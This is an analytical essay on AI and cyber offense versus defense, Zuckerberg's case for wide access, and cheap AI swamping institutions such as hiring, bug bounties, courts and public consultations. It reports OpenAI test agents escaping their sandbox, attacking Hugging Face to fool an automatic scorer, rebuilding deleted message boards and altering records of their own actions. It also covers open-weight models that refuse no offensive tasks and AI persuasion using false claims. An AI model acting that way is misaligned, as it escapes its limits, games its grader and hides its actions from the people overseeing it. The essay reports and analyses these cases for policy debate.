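Attacking a computer network requires neither hands-on skill nor scarce materials. A model that can plan an attack can also run the commands, and an attacker loses little if an attempt fails. The evidence is also more recent, and much of it concerns open-weight models.

Most of the evidence is about two models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, which calls itself Z.ai abroad. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the first model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released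 in February 2026.

Despite its similar scores, GLM-5.2 didn't complete any attack scenario from start to finish in a harder test by the security research firm Irregular. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes the test, in which a model has to get through a simulated network in several dependent stages. GLM-5.2 often managed the reconnaissance or an early break-in, then failed to build on it.

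Its successor, GLM-5.3, came out in August 2026 and completed three of Irregular's 13 scenarios at least once each, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). It moved between machines and wrote and repaired its own tools. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. The strongest closed models are well ahead. GPT-6 Astra completed nine out of ten scenarios in a separate test that was not identical, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

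"At least once" is a generous standard, but reasonable for judging an attacker who can try again. There is more reason to doubt the results of a different test, in which Irregular planted flaws in open-source software and had GLM-5.3 look for them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, Irregular found that the model had used code memorized from its training, sometimes as an early clue to the answer. A model that finds a planted flaw by recalling the original code may do much worse on software it has never seen.

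Tests by Anthropic still suggest real ability. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that in 50 of 410 attempts, GLM-5.3 developed working attacks on the part of Chrome that runs web-page code. That nearly matthe 56 successes of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic restricts, even though anyone can download GLM-5.3. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to stress the danger of open weights. But the US government also considers GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks, and puts it about four months behind the leading American systems.

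The cost was low too. A smaller version of GLM-5.3 turned two known software flaws into a working attack with eight hours of computer time, 20 minutes of a person's attention and $20.40 in fees. At that price, $10,000 would pay for about 490 such jobs. Because the flaws were already public, the attack would mainly threaten people who hadn't yet installed the fix. The person involved was also a researcher, and a complete beginner might need longer or fail.

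A model can be capable of a task and still refuse to do it. SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, gave GLM-5.2 offensive cyber tasks and biology tasks with both harmful and legitimate uses, and it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks either. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models, though it also found that the model might be harder to manipulate with crafted prompts than other Chinese open-weight models.

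Nearly all the protection that closed models showed in *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of harmless and risky cyber requests, came from the service around the model. Of the 5,614 refusals by closed models, 99.5% came from the provider's content filters or from the provider switching the request to another model. The models themselves explicitly refused only 28 times. Anyone who stole the weights would therefore avoid nearly all of the protection. The filters also block a lot of legitimate work. Claude Opus 5.5 complied with only 37.6% of the safe requests, though it succeeded at 78.1% of those it accepted. Three open-weight models, which faced fewer restrictions, completed about 59% to 64% of the risky tasks, a larger share than any closed model.

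Training open-weight models to refuse more would not help much. Anthropic's researchers altered GLM-5.3 to refuse less, and it could still do most of its normal work. Refusals therefore hinder would-be network attackers mainly during the few months when only a closed model is good enough for the job.

To do damage on a national scale, an attacker would have to keep up many intrusions at once or break into a system on which much of the country depends. AI makes it easier to keep up many intrusions because a program, unlike a human team, can run in many copies. Amodei writes that AI-led attacks have already taken place at large scale, including state-sponsored espionage. But state-sponsored spies have government backing, so their attacks are weak evidence of what a small group could do.

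Cyberattackers also have different motives. Many attack computers for money, so the one-in-a-million figure from the calculation would be far too low here. But a gang that wants a ransom needs victims who can still pay, so it has little to gain from bringing down a country's hospitals and banks at once. The few people who would want to do that might cause severe disruption, the lowest of the three degrees of catastrophe. Amodei worries less about cyberattacks than about biological attacks because they are much less likely to kill people and he thinks defenders have some hope of keeping up.

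## If everyone has powerful AI, do attackers or defenders gain more?

An AI model that finds security flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders. Mark Zuckerberg's case for wide access depends on this. In Meta's August 10, 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he argues that unequal access is the real danger and that the safest course is to give everyone superintelligence, his word for AI beyond human capacity.

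### Zuckerberg's case

Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were in the wrong. If everyone had one, cases would depend less on who could afford the better lawyer, and justice would be fairer than it is today. He makes the same argument about hacking. If only one person had a superintelligent hacker, they could break into almost any system. If everyone had one, people would use it to find and fix the flaws in their own systems, making those systems more secure than they are now.

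He expects defenders to gain more than attackers because they will have more computing power, just as police and armies already have more weapons than criminals do. The extra computing power will let them get more intelligence out of the same models, and sometimes they will also have better models. In the near term, he wants AI companies to give governments early versions of new models so that engineers can repair critical infrastructure.

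He also expects AI systems to check one another. An agent working for one person would compete with agents working for others, much as rival companies restrain each other today. On this view, the most dangerous thing a company could do is train a very powerful model and keep it for itself, because no other system could check it.

This argument has considerable merit, because security staff find flaws by attacking their own systems, and a model that refuses to discuss attacks is little use to them. It could be right even though Meta, which publishes open-weight models, has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* notes that the essay's policy proposals closely match the company's business needs.

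Legal disputes are a poor guide to hacking, though. When both sides have equally good lawyers, a judge still decides the case, so the result should depend more on the facts, at least while the courts can handle the number of cases. No judge decides whether an attacker gets into a hospital's computers. Giving both sides the same tool makes the hospital safer only if the tool helps with defense at least as much as with attack.

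### One gap or many steps

The offense-defense balance refers to whether a technology makes it easier to attack or to defend, for a given level of spending on each side. It varies by type of attack and depends partly on how many things have to go right for the attacker.

Suppose a country relies on 1,000 computer systems, each with a 0.1% chance of having an open flaw that an attacker can use. If the flaws are independent, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If AI helps defenders cut each system's chance of an open flaw to 0.01%, the chance of any breach falls to just under 10%. Defenders can gain a lot without making any system perfect. But if the country later relies on 10,000 such systems, the chance of a breach returns to 63%.

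Many organisations use the same software, so they often share the same flaws. If all 1,000 systems ran only the same program, the chance of any breach would be 0.1%, but a breach would expose all of them. Shared software therefore makes breaches rarer but larger, and it allows one repair to protect everybody.

Many attacks work only if several steps in a row succeed, which favors the defender. An attacker with a 50% chance at each of five steps completes all of them about 3% of the time. If AI raises the chance at each step to 80%, the attacker succeeds about 33% of the time, so a moderate improvement in skill makes the whole attack about ten times as likely to work. Repetition also helps the attacker, since even at 3% per attempt, 50 attempts give about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once.

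But every failed attempt gives the defender a chance to notice the attack. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found in March 2026 that AI-run attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Attacks run by better models may be harder to detect.

### What happens as both sides invest more

If attackers and defenders both get ten times better at finding flaws, it is tempting to assume that nothing changes. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, show why this is wrong. Their simplest model of cyberattacks has a system with *N* flaws. The attacker can find *A* of them and the defender, who fixes whatever they find, can find *D*. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed. If each side finds flaws at random, the expected number of usable flaws is:

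min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

The number of flaws an attacker can use is the number it finds multiplied by the share the defender missed. In a system with 100 flaws, if each side can find 10, the attacker has 9 usable flaws, because the two searches hardly overlap. If each can find 50, the attacker has 25. After that the number falls, to 9 when each side can find 90 and to zero when both can find all 100.

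Equal progress helps the attacker first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling, and they find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. In 1940, France's Maginot Line fortifications did not extend along the Belgian border, and Germany took advantage of the gap. They suggest that France might have been much better off if both sides had had twice the resources, because a line that covers the whole border is worth far more than twice as much as a line that covers half.

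The model also limits Zuckerberg's point about computing power. Greater resources help defenders, but what matters most is whether they are enough to find nearly every flaw. If an attacker can find 5 of the 100 flaws, a defender who also finds 5 leaves the attacker with 4.75 usable flaws on average. A defender with ten times the ability finds 50 and leaves 2.5. Reducing the average to 0.25 requires finding 95.

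Two of the model's assumptions are doubtful for AI. It treats the attacker's and defender's searches for flaws as unrelated, but if both use similar AI systems, they will probably find similar flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this would favor the defender. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but Woodward and Rogoyski note that people with little coding skill now use AI to write software that ends up in company systems. If flaws appear faster than defenders can find them, defenders will never reach the end of the curve that favors them.

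Defenders also have to patch the flaws they find. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models discovery and patching as separate steps, each of which has to outpace the growth in attacks. In its baseline case, attacks grow at a net rate of 0.15, while defenders discover flaws at 0.25 and patch them at 0.20, and the expected total is 34 exploits. Doubling the abilities of both sides raises the attackers' rate to 0.55 and the patching rate to 1.20, but the discovery rate only to 0.50. Attacks then outpace discovery, and the expected total has no limit, however good the patching is. The numbers are illustrative, but they show that equal improvement on both sides can leave defenders unable to contain attacks they could contain before.

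These models predict different long-run effects from equal progress, so it would be premature to conclude that AI favors one side. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that asking which side has the advantage isn't very useful, because the goal either way is to push the balance further toward defense.

### What defensive AI has done so far

The best news for defenders is that AI can fix software flaws as well as find them. The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended in August 2025. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the competing systems could find, exploit and patch flaws in real open-source projects on their own. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers had known about. It found the flaw early enough for developers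 to fix it before anyone exploited it.

Companies that use AI heavily for security also save more than $2 million per breach on average, according to an IBM survey that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. Those companies are probably richer and better run, so AI may not account for all of the savings.

None of this shows how well AI defenders do against AI attackers. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 23 contests, each between two teams of AI agents. Each team had to protect a computer with security flaws while trying to break into the other team's identical computer. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, and each contest lasted 15 minutes. Whether attackers or defenders did better depends on what counts as a successful defense.

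| What the team achieved | Share of 46 team results |
|---|---|
| Attack: got into the other team's computer | 28.3% |
| Defense: patched at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defense: patched a flaw and kept the service fully running | 23.9% |
| Defense: did both and kept every intruder out | 15.2% |

By the easiest standard, which didn't require the service to keep running, defenders did much better than attackers, and the difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.019). But the defending agents often broke one thing while fixing another, and many real defenders can't accept that. A hospital, for example, can't shut down its network to protect its records. When the service had to keep running, the difference between the two sides was not statistically significant.

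Either side could still have an advantage, since the 95% interval for the gap between getting in and patching without disruption runs from a 14-point lead for defenders to a 22-point lead for attackers. The setup also favored defense in some ways, because the defending agents had full control of their machines from the start and 15 minutes is short for an attack with several stages. People sometimes had to step in to redirect the agents. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software. The study is useful evidence against the idea that attackers always win, but it doesn't show much about how today's models would do.

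### Who installs the patch?

The strongest reason to think defenders will eventually win in software is that a company can write a patch once and send it to a billion devices at almost no extra cost. However, a patch protects only those who install it, and many organisations are slow to do so.

In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) call slow defenders "trailing-edge organizations". These have few security staff and rely on old software that is expensive to replace. A British government survey found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year. Providers of critical infrastructure are often small organisations with the same problems.

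Neglecting security has often been a reasonable gamble for companies, because criminals need skilled people to run attacks and there are far more vulnerable companies than skilled attackers. An attack that costs $5,000 in labor and brings in $1,000 on average isn't worth running. If AI cuts the cost to $50, the same company becomes a profitable target without having changed anything. Murphy and Stone expect this to expose many organisations that were never worth attacking before, and they note that companies tend to increase security spending only after suffering an attack.

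AI also shortens the time available to install a patch. In 2017 research cited by Murphy and Stone, Ablon and Bogart found that experts took about three weeks on average to turn a flaw into a working attack. The small version of GLM-5.3 took eight hours of computer time. The flaws were different, so the comparison is rough. By these figures, a company that installs updates after two weeks used to be about a week ahead of an attacker and is now almost two weeks behind.

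Wide access to AI may well improve security for well-funded companies, as Zuckerberg expects. AI could also help other companies, for example if their suppliers used it to find flaws and installed the fixes automatically. But this takes time, and Zuckerberg warns that delaying American releases by even a month could end the country's lead. A month's delay would give little help to businesses that have no plan to install updates within two weeks.

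So far, AI-run attacks have mostly exploited old weaknesses such as default passwords and unpatched systems. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that AI does not yet enable attackers to break into organisations that do the security basics well. This is encouraging because the basics are cheap compared with what a large technology company spends on security, but it is hard to get all other organisations to do them before they become targets.

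### Bodies cannot be patched overnight

Software defenders have advantages that doctors lack. Once developers find a flaw, they can usually remove it, and they can copy the fix perfectly. Identifying a new virus doesn't protect anyone until someone designs a vaccine or drug, tests it on people, manufactures it and delivers it to billions of people individually. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published, but the first COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months to reach the public in Western countries, and that was exceptionally fast. Even if AI could cut the design time to nothing, most of the delay would remain.

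Defenders with better AI can still lose if their task is harder than the attackers', which weakens Zuckerberg's argument about computing power. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable model for predicting protein structures, which may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker model.

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens for future work. In their models, defenders catch up because the number of gaps is limited and a fully defended gap is safe. Neither seems true of biology if defenders have to prepare a separate treatment for every possible pathogen. Both are closer to true of defenses that work against many pathogens at once, such as cleaner indoor air or screening of DNA orders. A society that wanted the benefits of wide access to powerful AI would have to build those defenses first,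 and most of them require construction or regulation rather than more AI.

Zuckerberg partly accepts this. For biology, he puts less weight on giving everyone the same tools, and proposes controlling how harmful materials are produced and distributed and approving treatments faster. He also points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. He would change the strategy if harmful examples began to appear.

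Platformer objects that he never explains how this would work for a harm that society can't learn from by trial and error, such as an engineered pandemic. This is a good objection, because waiting for examples makes sense when the first few are likely to be small, but the first example of something that spreads by itself could be a disaster.

### Do AI systems check one another?

In July 2026, many AI agents that had the chance to check one another cooperated in an attack instead. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, with their usual safeguards off. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged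 some 70,000 messages on a message board they weren't supposed to have, and that about 700 of them went on to take part in the attack.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. They concluded that the agents, which could already produce answers without solving the problems properly, attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early reports had assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test. Agents also divided up the work of hiding what they had done, which included altering records of their own actions.

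At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part, according to a passage of the investigators' report that a reader quotes on the forum LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. The other agents continued. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on July 19, and OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on July 20, after Hugging Face had contained the breach and announced it. According to Platformer, OpenAI had earlier found and deleted the agents' message boards, and the agents had rebuilt them.

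Zuckerberg could fairly reply that these agents came from one company and were all working on the same test, while he has in mind agents from several companies, working for people with different interests. The attack is therefore a poor test of his claim, but it does count against the simpler idea that a large number of agents is safe because some will restrain the rest. If billions of people used copies of the same few models, their agents might be less independent of one another than their owners are. Agents with different owners could also share an interest in deceiving whatever system monitors or grades them.

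Woodward and Rogoyski reject the description of the agents as having "gone rogue". They argue that OpenAI switched off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test, and that the models pursued their task by any means available. They are right to hold OpenAI responsible, but this doesn't make the outcome much more comforting, because careless owners would be common if everyone had such agents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the investigators themselves doubt better security would be enough to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

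The attack on Hugging Face supports Zuckerberg's view more. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that when Hugging Face staff asked leading American models to help analyse the attack, the models refused because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. The staff instead ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own computers. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that they used it to work through more than 17,000 log entries and find out what the intruders had reached.

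EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's team had already contained the intrusion when it used GLM-5.2 for the forensic review. Zuckerberg therefore overstates the case when he cites it as an example of companies using open models to patch vulnerabilities. Still, the team needed the review to learn which passwords and systems were no longer safe, and the companies with the strongest models had not helped.

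Defenders can also lose access for political reasons. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski write that Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough, so it switched the models off for everyone. The more widely used one was not available abroad again until July 1. No government could have cut defenders off from an open-weight model they had already downloaded.

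In response to the claim that open models help defenders more than attackers, Amodei said the opposite is at least as likely where attackers have a strong natural advantage, and that careful testing before release should determine which is true of each model. A compromise is to vet defenders and give them the less restricted models. OpenAI did this for Hugging Face, but only after the attack. Vetting works best for organisations that apply before they need the models, and trailing-edge organisations are the least likely to apply early.

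### Distribution does not solve control

Zuckerberg's critics say he treats safety as a matter of who holds power over AI, when it may be that nobody can reliably control it. Giving everyone a copy of a model doesn't help if its developer can't control even one. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI safety, responded by asking what makes Meta think anyone could control something far smarter and faster than people. They also note that one of Meta's own models had recently hacked another company.

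One critic, Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, agrees with Zuckerberg that shared access to open-source AI is important for protection against hacking. But he objects that if everyone used Meta's systems, Meta would be the one to benefit.

Zuckerberg argues that a company can't reach billions of users without solving the problem of making agents do what their users want, because people won't trust an agent with their private affairs if it works against them. But users can judge only what they can see. The agents that attacked Hugging Face altered their own records, and OpenAI took a week to find out what they had done, even though it had far more access than any customer has. Agents could therefore seem trustworthy to billions of users without being so. An agent that faithfully did what its user wanted would also do so for malicious users, so the question of whether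 everyone else could defend themselves would remain.

His essay also describes one way the balance of power could fail. An AI that improved itself, he writes, might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each unit of computing power, and could then outweigh everybody else while using only a fraction of the world's computers. He proposes that AI companies devote the large majority of their computing power to what people want. But if they kept 95% for people and gave 5% to a system that alone had the hundredfold improvement, that system would have more than five times the effective computing power of everyone else combined. The proposal works only if the improvement spreads to other people's agents almost as soon as the system finds it, and the company that owned the system would have a strong commercial reason to keep it secret.

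## What happens to institutions that rely on thinking being expensive?

Employers, courts, journals and governments rely on good documents taking work to produce. A tailored cover letter suggests that the applicant understands the job and wants it. Judges can hear everyone who sues partly because suing is slow and expensive. A minister who gets 500 different letters about a new road concludes that people care about it.

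Cheap AI can undermine institutions that rely on thinking being expensive, even if no one breaks a rule. If an honest applicant, tenant or protester can produce the same document in a minute, the reader learns less from it and has far more to read. An institution can have either problem without the other.

### Why a free letter tells an employer nothing

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how effort can convey information. A costly signal is an action that is easier for people with some hidden quality than for people without it, so only those who have it find the action worthwhile.

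Suppose a tailored letter raises an applicant's chance of getting a $100 job by ten percentage points, which makes the letter worth $10. A good programmer understands the job at once and writes the letter in time worth $5. A poor one has to look everything up, which takes time worth $20, and doesn't bother. An employer who sees a tailored letter then knows that a good programmer sent it. The signal works as long as:

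cost to a good applicant < benefit of the letter < cost to a poor applicant

Now suppose AI cuts both costs by 95%, to 25 cents and $1. The poor programmer still pays four times as much, but both costs are far below $10, so everyone sends a tailored letter. If half the applicants are good, the chance that a tailored letter comes from a good programmer falls from 100% to 50%, the same as picking at random. Employers no longer have a reason to read the letters, even if the letters are better written.

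### Job applications after ChatGPT

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short digital jobs. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024 and the 2.7 million applications for them. Each application includes a price and a short written proposal. The researchers used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click records to measure how long the applicant spent on it.

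Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as asking for $26 less, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Better proposals came from applicants who had made more effort and were more likely to finish the job, so employers had good reason to value them. After AI writing tools spread, employers were willing to pay much less extra for an applicant with a better proposal, and the scores no longer predicted who would finish. Among proposals written with the job site's own AI tool, those with higher scores tended to involve less effort.

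The average number of applications per job also rose, from 29 to 63. Many of the newer applicants had never won a job on the site, so AI may not explain the whole increase.

In Galdin and Silbert's simulation of a market where written proposals carry no information, employers hire the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Nobody has observed that shift directly. In the actual data, the share of jobs that led to a hire fell to 97% of its earlier level, and the completion rate fell to 99%. These figures suggest that the market kept working, but they don't refute the simulation, because it also predicts only a 1.5% fall in hiring and because a worker can complete a job badly. Even in the simulation, the total loss to workers and employers is only about 1%, and the harm falls mainly on good workers who can no longer prove their ability.

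Other research mostly agrees. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the introduction of the AI tool on the same website by comparing workers with and without access. Access led to more tailored cover letters and more callbacks, and weaker writers' letters improved most. Letters became less informative, but Cui and colleagues found no evidence that wages or the overall hiring rate changed. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that AI improved weaker applicants' letters without getting them more interviews, because the gains were in standard passages that mattered little to recruiters.

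Employers could respond by paying applicants for a short trial task, interviewing them live or looking at their past work. Trials and interviews shift effort from the applicant to the employer, and relying on past work hurts newcomers. Past work may also be a poor guide to ability. On Freelancer.com, reputation and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the differences in estimated ability. If AI can pass the trial task too, the employer again can't tell applicants apart, though this matters less if AI can also do the job.

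### More reports than anyone can check

The most detailed record of overload comes from curl, a free data-transfer program that runs in phones, cars and televisions. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes counts of the security reports that strangers send in. He wrote in a July 2025 blog post that each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours apiece. A report that costs its sender a few cents can therefore take up to 12 hours of skilled work.

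| Period | Reports to curl | Share confirmed as security flaws |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | About 6 a month | About 15% |
| 2025 | About 2 a week by July | Below 5% |
| Spring 2026 | More than 1 a day | 15% to 16% |

In 2025, many of the bug reports sent to the curl project described flaws that an AI model had made up, in long and confident prose. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) explains why the project stopped paying for reports in January 2026. curl had paid about $500 for a minor flaw, so someone who can generate a report for 10 cents breaks even if one in 5,000 succeeds.

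The reports then got better, which added to the workload because maintainers can throw out junk but feel obliged to fix real flaws. By April 2026, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), nearly every report involved AI, and the share of real flaws had returned to or passed its old level. The following month, his *curl up 2026 summary* said reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate. He was spending almost all his working days on them, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours.

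In November 2026, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 vulnerability reports at once. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed another 36 as ordinary bugs. So 41 of the 45 reports described something worth fixing, though most of it was trivial.

Curl may be an extreme case. Over the year before it stopped paying, reports to comparable projects such as Ruby and Rails stayed flat or fell slightly. In an informal poll on social media, developers of more than two dozen other projects have since told Stenberg that they see the same rise in good reports. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, called its security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because so many people find the same flaws with the same tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026).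 These are anecdotes, though from people in a good position to know. When Google stopped taking reports of flaws in its open-source products on October 1, 2026, it said that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were not valid but gave no figures, TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* reports. Junk is still a problem for some programs that pay.

A refundable deposit could restore the difference in cost that Spence's theory requires. Suppose each reporter pays $20 and gets it back if the flaw is real. Somebody who is right 80% of the time loses $4 per report on average, while somebody who is right 2% of the time loses $19.60. Stenberg has so far rejected charging reporters, because international payments are burdensome and a fee would keep out some people who find real flaws.

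He had less success with rules about AI. According to LWN, a news site about free software, a form asking people whether they had used AI in their reports worked three or four times before people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because a banned user could open a new account the next day.

GitHub, which hosts software projects, now demands a working demonstration of each reported flaw. AI can often produce one, so a demonstration no longer shows effort, but a maintainer can still run it to see whether the claim is true. Stenberg makes a similar point about proposed changes to curl's code, which go through about 200 automated checks before a person needs to look at them. Institutions should cope best where a machine can easily check a document, however little work went into writing it.

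Maintainers can also use AI to sort reports and write repairs. But sorting doesn't help much when there are too many accurate reports, and the repairs are unreliable. TechRadar reports that 49.3% of the AI-written patches tested in 2026 by researchers at the security company 1Password left at least one way to exploit the flaw. Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its monthly update of March 2026 and 966 in September's. A company that large can add staff, but curl has a handful of maintainers, most of whom have other jobs.

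Scientific publishing is closer to curl than to Microsoft, because unpaid experts do most of the reviewing. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, received about 9,500 papers in 2020 and about 21,600 in 2025. The field also grew quickly in those years, so these counts don't show how much of the increase came from AI-assisted writing. Reviewers also have no automated check for whether a paper's argument is sound.

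### A lawyer for everyone, but the same number of judges

Zuckerberg expects fairer trials if everyone has a superintelligent lawyer. The consultant Jeremy Daly replies, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta* (2026), that courts are already backlogged, and that litigants using AI could wear each other down with endless motions and demands for documents. Daly offers no data, but a good economic argument supports his view.

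Most civil disputes end in a settlement, partly because trials are expensive. In the standard economic model, the two sides can settle if going to trial would cost them more in total than the amount they disagree about:

(*p* − *q*) × *J* < total cost of a trial

Here *J* is the sum at stake, *p* is the claimant's estimate of the claimant's chance of winning, and *q* is the defendant's estimate of the same chance. If a trial over $10,000 would cost each side $2,000, the two sides can settle even when their estimates differ by almost 40 percentage points. If AI cuts the cost to $100 each, they can settle only if their estimates are within two points. So more disputes go to trial when lawyers are cheaper, unless cheaper lawyers also bring the two sides' estimates much closer together.

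If both sides of a dispute ask good models, they may get similar forecasts, which might make them more likely to settle. Some people would also learn from an honest model that they have no case. Whether this outweighs the lower cost of fighting is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a landlord with 1,000 tenants and two neighbors arguing over a fence.

Even a modest rise in filings can cause long delays in a busy court. Suppose a small-claims judge can decide 100 cases a month. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from filing to decision is 1/(100 − *n*) months, where *n* is the number of new cases a month. With 90 new cases, the average is about three days. With 99 it is a month, so 10% more filings make the wait ten times as long. At 100 or more, the backlog grows without limit. Courts schedule hearings weeks ahead, so real waits are longer than these,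 but they also grow much faster than filings when a court is near capacity.

A court can use AI to summarise documents and spot missing ones, so each judge could decide more cases. Handing over the decision itself is harder, because people who lose have less reason to accept a ruling that nobody with authority has considered. More judges would also help, but legislatures have to pay for them. Higher filing fees would quickly reduce the number of cases, mostly by turning away poor people.

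Some of the extra filings would be justified. In 2022 the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated that low-income Americans got too little legal help, or none, for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. A tenant who used to lose by default and now turns up with a proper defense adds to the court's workload, but the queue was shorter before because such tenants stayed away. Effort was always a crude filter, because it kept out people who were ill, busy or bad at writing along with those who had no case.

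Cheap expertise helps most where one person's gain isn't another's loss. A person who finally understands a test result, or learns that they qualify for a benefit, takes nothing from anyone else. A better cover letter, by contrast, helps an applicant mainly by moving them ahead of others. Medicine has bottlenecks too, though. Each person who seeks a scan on a model's advice lengthens the wait for the scanner, whether or not they needed it.

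### Made-to-order public opinion

Public consultations were easy to flood before language models existed. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net-neutrality rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million from a single college student. Officials can group comments that share a template and answer them together, but AI can give every comment a different life story and different reasons, so officials have to read them all or ignore them all.

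Researchers writing in the journal *Science* have argued that swarms of AI personas, each appearing to be an independent person, could create the appearance of a public consensus. People often judge which views are normal by what others seem to think, so a fake consensus could lead a real majority to stay silent. This is a forecast, and there is less evidence of what such swarms have already done. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, mention an operation that Anthropic disclosed in March 2025, which used about 100 fake accounts to manipulate public opinion. That shows a small-scale attempt, but not whether it changed anyone's mind.

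Identity checks are the most direct answer, because they stop one person from posing as 1,000. But they also end anonymity for people with good reason to want it, such as dissidents. And they can't stop 1,000 real people from each sending a letter that AI wrote for them, which may be a legitimate campaign. Officials who want to know what the public thinks can use a random survey instead of counting letters.

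Voting itself is well protected. Casting a ballot takes little effort and no eloquence, and electoral systems limit each person to one ballot by checking who is entitled to vote. The danger to elections comes earlier, when people are deciding how to vote.

The best evidence on whether AI can persuade people better than human experts comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly at Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute. The team ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved ratings 8.3 points more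 than the control chat did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters against the AI did not close the gap.

The AI won by volume, writing 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up. The fourth experiment tested behavior by letting people give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

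However, most of the effect on opinions wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

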